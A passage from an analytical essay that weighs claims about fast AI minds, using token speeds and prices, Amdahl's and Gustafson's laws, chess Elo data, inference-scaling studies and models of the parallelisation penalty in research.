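| Gemini 4 Neon | 110 | 33 | 2.5 days | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 260 | 77 | 26 hours | Artificial Analysis, multiplied by Anthropic's factor |
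| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 9 hours | OpenAI |

If the third column gave the true value of *s*, "years of thought in days" would already describe ordinary services, at least for thinking that needs nothing from outside. Bostrom's mind at 10,000 times human speed would still be far off. It would have to produce 33,000 tokens a second, finishing each in 30 microseconds. A single exchange between the eight H100s in Epoch AI's example takes at least that long, and a large model spread over several chips needs hundreds of exchanges per token.

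The calculated speedup depends heavily on the human rate used. In the LessWrong discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the original poster compared models with a person who types about one word a second. A model producing 750 tokens a second is about 560 times as fast as that. Epoch AI recalls that a few years ago developers took 10 tokens a second as human reading speed, which would reduce the speedup to 75 times.

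The LessWrong author preferred to compare computation, which gave a very different answer. On a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A leading model of the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations for each token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. The author concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. On the same figures, even a model producing 750 tokens a second does less computation than one brain.

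This comparison measures how much computation takes place, not how soon a thought is finished. A system that reaches the same conclusion in a tenth of the time is ten times faster, however many operations it performs. The brain also spends much of its capacity on seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. But the comparison does show a weakness in measuring thinking speed by counting words. A mathematician may picture a surface, rotate it in her mind and notice that a proof must fail, all without forming a sentence. If a model has to write pages of text to reach the same conclusion, its token count overstates how much human thinking it has replaced.

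Models use different numbers of tokens to get similar results, so a token is not a fixed unit of thought. On one set of tests, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) recorded an average of 62,000 output tokens per task for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although both earned the same score. In coding, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5, again with similar scores. Measured by tokens, Opus would have done five times as much thinking as Astra for about the same result. The number of tokens needed also keeps changing with new releases. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

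Models also spend time before they write anything the user sees. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 232 seconds for the first token of Claude Fable 5.2's answer. At 103 tokens a second, the model could generate almost 24,000 tokens of reasoning in that time, equivalent to two hours of inner speech. A person might need more or less than two hours to get as far, depending on the question.

Rereading adds more time. When an AI agent uses a tool, it usually receives the whole history of its work again along with the tool's result. Over the full set of tests, Claude Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or 103 tokens read for each one written. Providers store the results of earlier reading so that the model doesn't have to process all of it again. Without those stored results, the delay can be long. Epoch AI sent GPT-5.6 Sol prompts of different lengths that were almost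 entirely new to it and asked for a one-word reply without any reasoning. The wait was about 1.2 seconds with 50,000 tokens of input and 18 seconds with 850,000, long enough for the Ultrafast version to write 13,500 tokens.

For the GPT models, the delay grew faster than the input length, probably because each token draws on all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the length. For Claude Sonnet 5, the delay grew almost in proportion to the length, by about 0.13 seconds for every additional 10,000 tokens.

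A working year of inner speech comes to about 24 million tokens, but the context windows of both model families, the amount of text they can take into account at once, hold only about a million. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default summarizes its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, so it would have to do this almost 90 times over the year. Human researchers also forget most of what they thought months earlier, but each summary may drop a detail that matters later.

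### How long whole tasks take

Timing complete tasks avoids having to convert tokens. Er reports the cleanest test, which used GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Cerebras ran the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same reasoning setting and agent software. Ultrafast was 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality.

That is well below the factor of 14 that OpenAI gives for token speed. If the model did generate tokens 14 times faster in this test, about 12 of every 100 minutes in the standard version were spent on something other than generating tokens. The other 88 minutes would shrink to about six, and the 12 would stay the same. Harris describes agents' work as a loop of generating text and using tools. Faster generation shortens the time between tool uses but doesn't speed up the tools themselves. The 12 minutes are an upper estimate, since 14 is a maximum that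 the test may not have reached.

Cerebras also timed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. It finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes with comparable accuracy. Sol Ultrafast was thus seven times faster, although Er puts the difference in token speed at a factor of eleven. The two models differ in more than their hardware, so the test is weaker evidence about step 2 than the GDPval result.

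When a model spends nearly all its time generating text, its token speed predicts its total time well. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Gemini 4 Neon takes about 21 minutes of inference per task and Gemini 4 Carbon takes about 36. Neon generates tokens 1.9 times as fast but uses 15% more of them, so it should finish tasks about 1.7 times as fast, and it does. Neon also scores slightly higher. But the two are different models, so Neon's extra speed may come more from its design than from better hardware.

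Other gains have little to do with token speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes simulated tests on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. On another benchmark, Mind2Web, Astra finished tasks 1.9 times faster, but OpenAI had also improved the software through which it controls the computer. Users benefit just as much from such gains, but they come from better methods and tools, so they are not evidence of what faster hardware would do.

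Comparisons with people are rarer. METR's estimate of "several times faster" is well below the factors of 16 to 33 that the ordinary modes in the table suggest, even though it includes the benefit of taking fewer steps.

A system can also match human ability without being faster than a person. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that any machine-learning system that performs a task at human level can also do it significantly faster than a person. The reply cited chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. Those programs show that step 1 can hold for a task while *s* is still below 1, but they don't refute the commenter's claim, because they relied on search rather than machine learning.

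## What a year of machine thought costs at different speeds

A working year of inner speech corresponds to 24 million tokens. In December 2026, that many tokens cost about $1,000 from a leading model at standard speed, and up to $7,200 at the highest speed with a published price. Both sums are small next to a researcher's salary, but they grow quickly if the model needs many more tokens than a person to reach the same result or keeps rereading its earlier work.

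### Standard, fast and Ultrafast

Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much and is up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI introduced the same trade-off for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

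OpenAI gave no price when it previewed Ultrafast in August. According to its price list, *Flagship models*, Ultrafast now costs $300 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, six times the standard rate. That buys up to eight times the speed. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

Actual speeds may be lower than these maximums. GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode should reach about 135 tokens a second, but OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees only a little over 80. OpenAI guarantees no particular speed for GPT-6 Astra's fast mode. Anthropic says its fast mode mainly speeds up the writing of tokens rather than shortening the wait for the first one.

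The table gives the time and output cost for a single uninterrupted line of thought. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists no speed for that model, so the GPT-6 Astra rows assume GPT-5.6 Sol's speed of 54 tokens a second. The GPT-5.6 Sol prices are promotional prices OpenAI offered until 30 November.

| Model and mode | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | 24 million tokens | 240 million tokens | 2.4 billion tokens |
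|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | $20 | 54 | 5.1 days, $480 | 51 days, $4,800 | 514 days, $48,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | $40 | up to 135 | 2.1 days, $960 | 21 days, $9,600 | 206 days, $96,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | $40 | 103 | 2.7 days, $960 | 27 days, $9,600 | 270 days, $96,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | $80 | up to 260 | 26 hours, $1,920 | 11 days, $19,200 | 108 days, $192,000 |
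| GPT-6 Astra, standard | $50 | 54 (assumed) | 5.1 days, $1,200 | 51 days, $12,000 | 514 days, $120,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | $100 | up to 135 (assumed) | 2.1 days, $2,400 | 21 days, $24,000 | 206 days, $240,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $300 | up to 430 (assumed) | 15 hours, $7,200 | 6.4 days, $72,000 | 64 days, $720,000 |

The larger amounts can represent ten or a hundred working years of thought. They can also represent one working year in which the model writes ten or a hundred tokens for each token's worth of human inner speech. Some models already use five times as many tokens as others to get similar results, so a factor of ten is quite possible.

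A factor of a hundred would remove most of the advantage. At standard speed, GPT-6 Astra would take 514 days to do what a person does in a year, and it would cost $120,000. At ultrafast speed, it would still finish in about two months, but it would cost $720,000.

### The cost of rereading

Suppose an agent's history is 100,000 tokens long and the agent writes 1,000 tokens between tool uses. It reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes, close to the 103 that Artificial Analysis recorded for Claude Fable 5.2.

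At that rate, an agent that writes 24 million tokens reads almost 2.5 billion. The cost depends on how much of this text the provider has stored, or "cached", from earlier requests. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary input price.

| Share of input that comes from the cache | Cost of reading | Total with $960 of output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $490 | $1,450 |
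| 95% | $1,460 | $2,420 |
| 80% | $4,350 | $5,310 |
| 0% | $19,800 | $20,700 |

An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at a time to a long history should stay near the top of the table as long as its history remains cached. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to cache text for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. If the cache expires while an agent waits overnight for an experiment, rereading 250,000 tokens costs $2 instead of 10 cents, which matters only if it happens hundreds of times.

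Very long histories cost more per token. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much per input token and one and a half times as much per output token. This may be why OpenAI's Codex summarizes its history before it reaches that length.

The full bill is probably moderately higher than the cost of output alone. Artificial Analysis spent $3,013 on a set of tests in which GPT-6 Astra wrote 42 million tokens. The output alone would cost $2,100 at list price, so everything else added 43%. At the same ratio, the total bill for 24 million output tokens would be about $1,720.

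Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that $300 would cover about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, along with the input tokens. An engineer spending that much could buy a working year of inner speech every five days, for about $1,440.

### Why faster answers cost more

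Faster service costs more per token because the chips serve fewer users each time they read the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a publicly downloadable Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips.

The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes about 870 microseconds. Each additional user adds half a microsecond, mostly for reading the stored record of that user's conversation. With more than about 870 users, arithmetic takes longer than reading, and generating one more token for every user takes 1.5 microseconds multiplied by the number of users.

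The following figures come from Epoch AI's formula for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 87 | 1,100 | 95,000 |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,690 | 77 | 667,000 |

Cutting the number of users from 869 to 87 makes each answer 43% faster but reduces the rack's total output by 86%, so the provider would have to charge about seven times as much per token to earn the same income. Cutting it from 8,690 to 869 makes each answer ten times faster without reducing total output.

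These numbers are too optimistic because the formula leaves out the fixed delays that limit real systems. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The adjustment added 5 milliseconds to each step, which limits even a lone user to 200 steps a second, though speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step. In practice, the steep part of the trade-off begins at much lower speeds than in the table.

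On Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, with their 44 gigabytes of memory each, Kimi K2.6 would need at least twelve for its weights alone.

### One fast mind or 48 slower copies

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and prices reflect how much chip time each token uses. GPT-6 Astra generates tokens eight times faster in Ultrafast mode and costs six times as much per token, so an hour of Ultrafast costs as much as 48 hours of standard service. The chips needed to run one Ultrafast copy could therefore run 48 standard copies.

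| Choice | Speed of each line of thought | Copies on the same budget | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast | 2.5 | 9.6 | 24 |
| Standard | 1 | 48 | 48 |

A fast copy costs five times as much per hour as a standard one, so the budget buys 9.6 fast copies. Together they write 24 times as many tokens as one standard copy.

The 48 standard copies write six times as many tokens as the single Ultrafast one, but they may not get six times as much done. Some will repeat each other's work, and all of them have to read what the others have found. This loss from splitting work among more workers is called the parallelisation penalty. The copies still get more done than the Ultrafast one if more than a sixth of their effort is useful. To beat fast mode for the same money, they need more than half of their effort to be useful, because fast mode costs twice as much per token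 as standard.

A thousand unrelated mathematics problems can easily be divided among 48 standard copies, so standard copies are the better purchase for that work. If each repair in a chain exposes the next fault, 47 of the 48 copies would have nothing to do. Most projects contain both kinds of work, and a laboratory can pay for speed only on the tasks that hold up other work.

Suppose a project is waiting on one chain of reasoning and also has 47 independent side problems, and that the chain and each side problem need 24 million output tokens apiece. Running everything on GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast would cost about $346,000. OpenAI sells a slower batch service at half the standard price. Running the chain on Ultrafast and the side problems on batch would cut the total to about $35,000.

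Speed is also worth buying when a person is waiting. In an hour at standard speed, Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 371,000 tokens, which cost $15. Fast mode would produce them 36 minutes sooner for $30, which is worthwhile if the person's time is worth more than $25 an hour. OpenAI describes researchers who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It says they are beginning to fit several rounds into one working day with Ultrafast.

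Anthropic originally advised customers to stay with standard speed for long independent runs, the kind the argument is about, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

### New abilities start out slow and expensive

Many models do better when they reason for longer, and developers can choose how much effort a model uses. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost about 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at maximum effort. Since the price per token was the same, the second drawing used more than seven times as many tokens and took roughly that many times as long to write.

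If a model can do a piece of research only at maximum effort, the work will be slow and expensive at first. The first machine to match a human researcher might therefore be only modestly faster than the human, even on good hardware.

Later models often do the same work for much less money. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, while costing roughly 6% as much per task and running nearly nine times faster. If AI first performed a skill at human speed and then became nine times faster at it every year, it would reach 365 times human speed after about two years and eight months. But one company's comparison is weak evidence for such a trend, and much of Luna's gain comes from using a different model rather than faster hardware.

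More recent releases show the same pattern. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token had fallen by only 20%, so most of the saving came from other sources, such as shorter reasoning or cheaper cached input.

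A lower token price does not guarantee a cheaper result. At maximum effort, Willison's pelican cost 63 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 89 cents with its successor, whose tokens are cheaper. According to CloudZero, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task.

### Demand may outgrow the supply of chips

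Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 input tokens, which resemble the work of agents. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable, the low figure is enough for about 14 million lines of thought at once.

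This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand is harder to measure, but the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to supply. Epoch AI expects that large models would then become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

By November, six months after that analysis, list prices had not risen in this way. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost 20% less per token than the models they replaced. Epoch AI acknowledges that its measures of demand are imperfect and that more efficient models could relieve the pressure. Providers can also ration service without raising prices, and Anthropic had already reduced quotas at busy times.

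A chip shortage would affect fast service most. If one Ultrafast copy uses as much chip time as 48 standard copies, a provider with customers waiting has a strong reason to charge more for Ultrafast or limit access to it.

### What list prices leave out

The price of a model's tokens can differ from the cost of producing them. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models as gross margin, while Kimi K2.6 sells for close to cost. On that guess, $960 worth of tokens would cost OpenAI about $480 to produce. Promotions lower prices without lowering that cost, and the temporary discount on GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast may be one.

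The premium for speed has also changed too quickly to reflect hardware alone. Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed. Fable 5.2 now offers the same speedup for twice the standard rate. The estimate of 48 standard copies for each Ultrafast one is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that OpenAI's prices follow its chip use.

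Providers also limit how much they will sell at list price. OpenAI asks fast-mode customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and may otherwise serve some requests at standard speed. No provider offers a large model at 10,000 times human speed, the speed at which Bostrom's fast mind writes a thesis in an afternoon, so that speed has no market price. The price cannot be estimated by multiplying today's premiums, because fixed delays between chips eventually prevent further gains in speed at any price.

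## Theoretical limits on what faster thinking can deliver

A laboratory would still have to wait for some things, however fast its hardware. On the strong reading of step 3, thinking is the only part of a project that takes time, but this is true of few projects. A formula from computing can be used to calculate how much difference the waiting makes.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's calendar time, so that the waiting share is 1 − *p*. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project speeds up by:

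1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

A five-year project might involve four years of thinking and one year of waiting. At 50 times human speed, the thinking would take 29 days and the whole project about 13 months. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need the 12 months of waiting. The table gives the calendar time for this project and for others with different shares of thinking.

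| Share of thinking | *s* = 10 | *s* = 50 | *s* = 1,000 | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 months | 31 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 80% | 17 months | 13 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 199 days | 54 days | 20 days | 18 days |
| 99.99% | 183 days | 37 days | 2 days | 4.4 hours |

Even an infinitely fast thinker could finish a five-year project in ten days only if waiting took up no more than about half a percent of the five years. Five years contain about 2.6 million minutes, so a full millionfold gain would require finishing the project in 2.6 minutes, including all the waiting, and a single phone call could take that long.

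The thinking time in the table is continuous, but people work only about 2,000 hours a year. A machine running nonstop at 50 times human speed would get through four years of working hours in just under a week. This shortens the project that is 80% thinking only slightly, from 13 months to just over 12, but halves the one that is 99% thinking, from 54 days to 27.

Only thinking that delays the project counts toward *p*. Reading papers while a reaction runs adds no time to a chemist's project, so reading faster would not shorten it.

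The formula is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He argued against building computers from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping that apparently had to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve this share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, which limited the gain from parallel processing to between five and seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved almost as much.

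Amdahl was thus defending serial speed, which the argument about fast minds also relies on. A faster processor finishes the housekeeping sooner too, but it cannot shorten the year a crop needs to grow. Delays of this kind set the limit in research.

Cerebras's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a small measured example. If the model did write 14 times faster while its tasks finished only 5.6 times faster, the formula limits the speedup on those tasks to about nine times, however fast the model writes. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of the bottlenecks in commercial aviation. The rest include physical tests, regulators, new production lines and the replacement of fleets. Even perfect AI would then speed up the whole industry by only about 1.4 times, though this result depends entirely on the 30% guess.

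### If the waiting can shrink

The formula treats waiting time as fixed, but a fast thinker could reduce it by running fewer tests, designing better ones or running several at once. In the project with 80% thinking, halving the wait saves six months, while going from 50 times human speed to infinite speed saves less than one month.

| Waiting that remains | Total at *s* = 50 | Overall speedup at *s* = 50 | Total at infinite speed |
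|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months | 4.6 | 12 months |
| 6 months (cut by half) | 7 months | 8.6 | 6 months |
| 1.2 months (cut by nine tenths) | 2.2 months | 28 | 1.2 months |

Finding a better design also takes thought, but a fast thinker can do a great deal of it in little time. At 50 times human speed, 50 subjective months of thinking take one calendar month. Cutting a wait from twelve months to six would therefore save time overall even if working out how took almost 25 subjective years. At human speed, it would save time only if working out how took less than six months.

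The share of time that past projects spent waiting is not a reliable measure of a fast machine's limit, because people planned those projects when thinking was slow, and running another test was often quicker than working out how to avoid it. But the formula doesn't show how much of the waiting more thought would eliminate. Even with nine tenths of it removed, the five-year project would take more than two months, and finishing it in days would require removing nearly all of the rest.

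*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects on the same grounds to AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid progress in AI. A related discussion, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, allows that excellent choices of experiment can partly make up for slowness in coding and running them, but concludes that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. Economists similarly ask how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research, as in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

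Another reply is that faster thinkers will take on larger problems. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The serial share of three programs was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they had made the problems bigger to suit the machine, and the serial part hardly grew. He argued that in practice people keep the running time fixed and do more within it.

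For the five-year project, this means keeping the year of waiting and filling the other four years with thought at 50 times human speed, which gives 200 subjective years of thinking. A human would need 201 years for the same work, so the speedup by Gustafson's measure is about 40, but the project still takes five years. His reply supports the claim that fast minds could attempt far more ambitious research, not that they would finish today's research in days. How much more they could achieve also depends on how much the later decades of those 200 years would add.

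### What more thinking time is worth in chess

Chess programs are useful here because a tester can give the same program more time and change nothing else. Testers measure the results in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with draws counting as half a win.

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had it play 1,000 games against a copy with an eighth of the thinking time. According to their *Useful data*, the version with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five, a lead of 218 Elo points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found nearly the same rate in the history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, where ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points.

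The gains usually shrink as thinking time grows. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that rose from 1,658 points without any search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Doubling the program's thinking time helped less at several seconds a move than at a fraction of a second.

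| Change | Elo points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 8 times the thinking time | 218 | 73 |
| Chess programs 1957–2019, 10 times the computing power | 242 | 73 |
| Self-play program, 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move | 137 | 41 |
| Fog of War chess, 1/16 to 1/8 of a second per move | 45 | 45 |
| Fog of War chess, 8 to 16 seconds per move | 16 | 16 |

Other estimates are higher. A formula for Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) implies 99 points per doubling. At 73 points per doubling, a program 50 times faster than its rival would lead by about 410 points and score 91%. At 16 points per doubling, it would lead by 90 points and score 63%.

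A better program can be more useful than a faster one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in short games, and 16 times as much in games six times as long. The newer program made better use of extra time, so its advantage grew.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models also gain from longer reasoning, but the size of the gain varies widely. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the gain on software tasks at about 25% when the token budget rises from one million to ten million. In two simulated multi-step cyberattacks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between ten million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. On the longer attack, better models made more difference than larger budgets. With ten million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps,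 while one from February 2026 completed 9.8.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Results in advanced mathematics kept improving well beyond the usual inference budgets, while some other benchmarks gained little. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, so a plateau in one year's models may not appear in the next year's. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, however, reports a plateau in every release period it covers. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much inference to catch up.

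More reasoning can even make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), models scored better when researchers stopped them as soon as they reached the right answer. A user could not do this without already knowing the answer, but the result shows that some of the extra thinking was harmful.

Single questions are a poor model of research, which can take years and allows people to build on earlier results. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, used a closer model, 14 open-ended problems such as writing faster code for AI chips. They let four AI agents use up to 100 million tokens on each problem and compared them with a method that starts afresh each time, carries nothing over between attempts, and keeps the best one.

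That method improves at a known rate. If one team makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, the best of the eleven belongs to the first team with a probability of 10/11. On the Elo scale this is a lead of exactly 400 points, and every further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400. (Here the points compare solutions to the same problem, so they don't correspond to points in chess.)

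The agents often beat the rate for independent attempts at first, since they could learn from their earlier attempts, but all of them had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, three separate sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones with the same total number of tokens. The best human contestants in past programming contests kept improving faster than the independent rate for days, and overtook agents that had levelled off within a day.

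In one long run described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and stopped, even after prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because they resumed the conversation in which they had decided to stop. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) followed an agent whose job was to improve other models. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agent used extra tokens to refine its original strategy but did not find a better one.

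One long run sometimes does better than several short ones. *Infrathon* (2026) tested this on optimising software for AI hardware, comparing one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that took the same total time. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems.

### Do these results apply to research?

Diminishing returns do not by themselves undermine *Y*/*s*, the years a person would need divided by the speedup. Suppose a proof takes a person ten years of thought, and the last five are much less productive than the first five. A machine doing the same thinking 100 times faster still finishes in a tenth of a year, because the ten years already include the slower progress. Diminishing returns do matter for claims about what a mind would achieve in a thousand subjective years, because no person has worked that long and there is no human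 record to divide by *s*.

AISI found that the computation an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even in the successful runs that used the least computation. If that holds for research, *s* should be about the same for long and short tasks. But the finding covers only software and cybersecurity tasks that agents completed, not problems they got stuck on.

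The agents that level off are mainly a problem for step 1. To match a human researcher over several years, a machine would have to keep learning as the contestants did, and the argument assumes that it can. Running today's agents faster would often just make them level off sooner.

The specific chess figures probably do not carry over to discovery. Chess has fixed rules and a limit in perfect play, while a discovery can open up questions nobody could have asked before. The general pattern extends to some practical sciences. Thompson and colleagues found that weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration all needed exponentially more computing power for steady improvement. Ten times as much computing power, for example, made three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate. These programs worked on set tasks, though, and could not change the question.

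The history of science is relevant here but hard to interpret. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances and found that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, since scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Another commenter thought the easy discoveries were gone, because each of his experiments on graphene had been far more complicated than the last.

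A single fast mind would avoid much of the first problem because it would not have to read thousands of colleagues' papers. It would still face the second if easy discoveries really are running out. One participant knew of no readily available evidence that clearly favoured either explanation. The commenter who blamed organisation replied that fame goes mostly to scientists who already have it, so a shortage of easy discoveries would explain little.

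### The parallelisation penalty

Organisational problems also limit what a laboratory can gain from running more copies of a model. A common model of this loss assumes that *N* workers achieve *N*^*k* times as much as one, where *k* lies between 0 and 1. If *k* is 1, nothing is lost. If *k* is 0.4, a severe penalty, 50 copies do the work of about five.

One worker at 50 times normal speed does 50 times as much work, without the losses that come from dividing work among copies. Matching that output would take about 17,700 copies at normal speed. On a five-year project that includes one year of waiting, 50 copies would finish in 22 months and the single fast worker in 13.

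The penalty also affects which speed is worth buying. One Ultrafast copy of GPT-6 Astra costs as much as 48 standard copies. Together, the standard copies achieve more than the Ultrafast copy if *k* is above 0.54, and less if *k* is below 0.54.

Forecasts with very large numbers of copies are even more sensitive to *k*. If *N* copies each run at *s* times human speed, together they do the work of *s* × *N*^*k* people. With no penalty (*k* = 1), Amodei's million instances at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people. With *k* at 0.7 the figure is about 158,000, and with *k* at 0.4 it is about 2,500.

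Chess provides a measured value of *k*, because Stockfish can divide a search among several processor threads. Eight threads gained 179 points over one, compared with 218 for eight times the thinking time. Eight threads therefore performed like one thread running about 5.5 times as fast, which makes *k* about 0.82. Amdahl's estimate that two processors sharing a memory would perform like 1.8 processors gives a similar value, 0.85. In chess, the loss from dividing a search gets smaller as searches get longer. But dividing a search is much easier than dividing a research project, in which people have to agree on what to try and explain their results to one another.

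Trammell objects to using a fixed *k* at all. Under the formula, doubling the number of workers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough workers could finish any project in any amount of time, however short. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. There must be a ceiling on how many workers a project can use at once, and better tools for dividing and combining work would raise it.

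AI copies might have a much higher ceiling than people because they can begin with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their notes directly. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Faster thinking cannot finish a project in days if the project includes a month of unavoidable waiting. In less clear-cut cases, the possible speedup depends on how much waiting would remain after a fast thinker had redesigned the work, and records of human projects don't contain that figure.

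The value of *k* for research is also unknown. Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be divided, and he proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Measuring their progress over a fixed period would show when additional agents start to repeat one another's work. A similar test for speed would run the same agent on the same problem for the same number of days at standard and Ultrafast speed.

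## The dispute over whether thought can replace experiments and data

People have argued since at least 2008 about how far extra thought could reduce a project's waiting time. That year, Yudkowsky published a story in which thought replaces nearly all experiments, and Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published an essay denying that thought could do this.

### Kelly's objection

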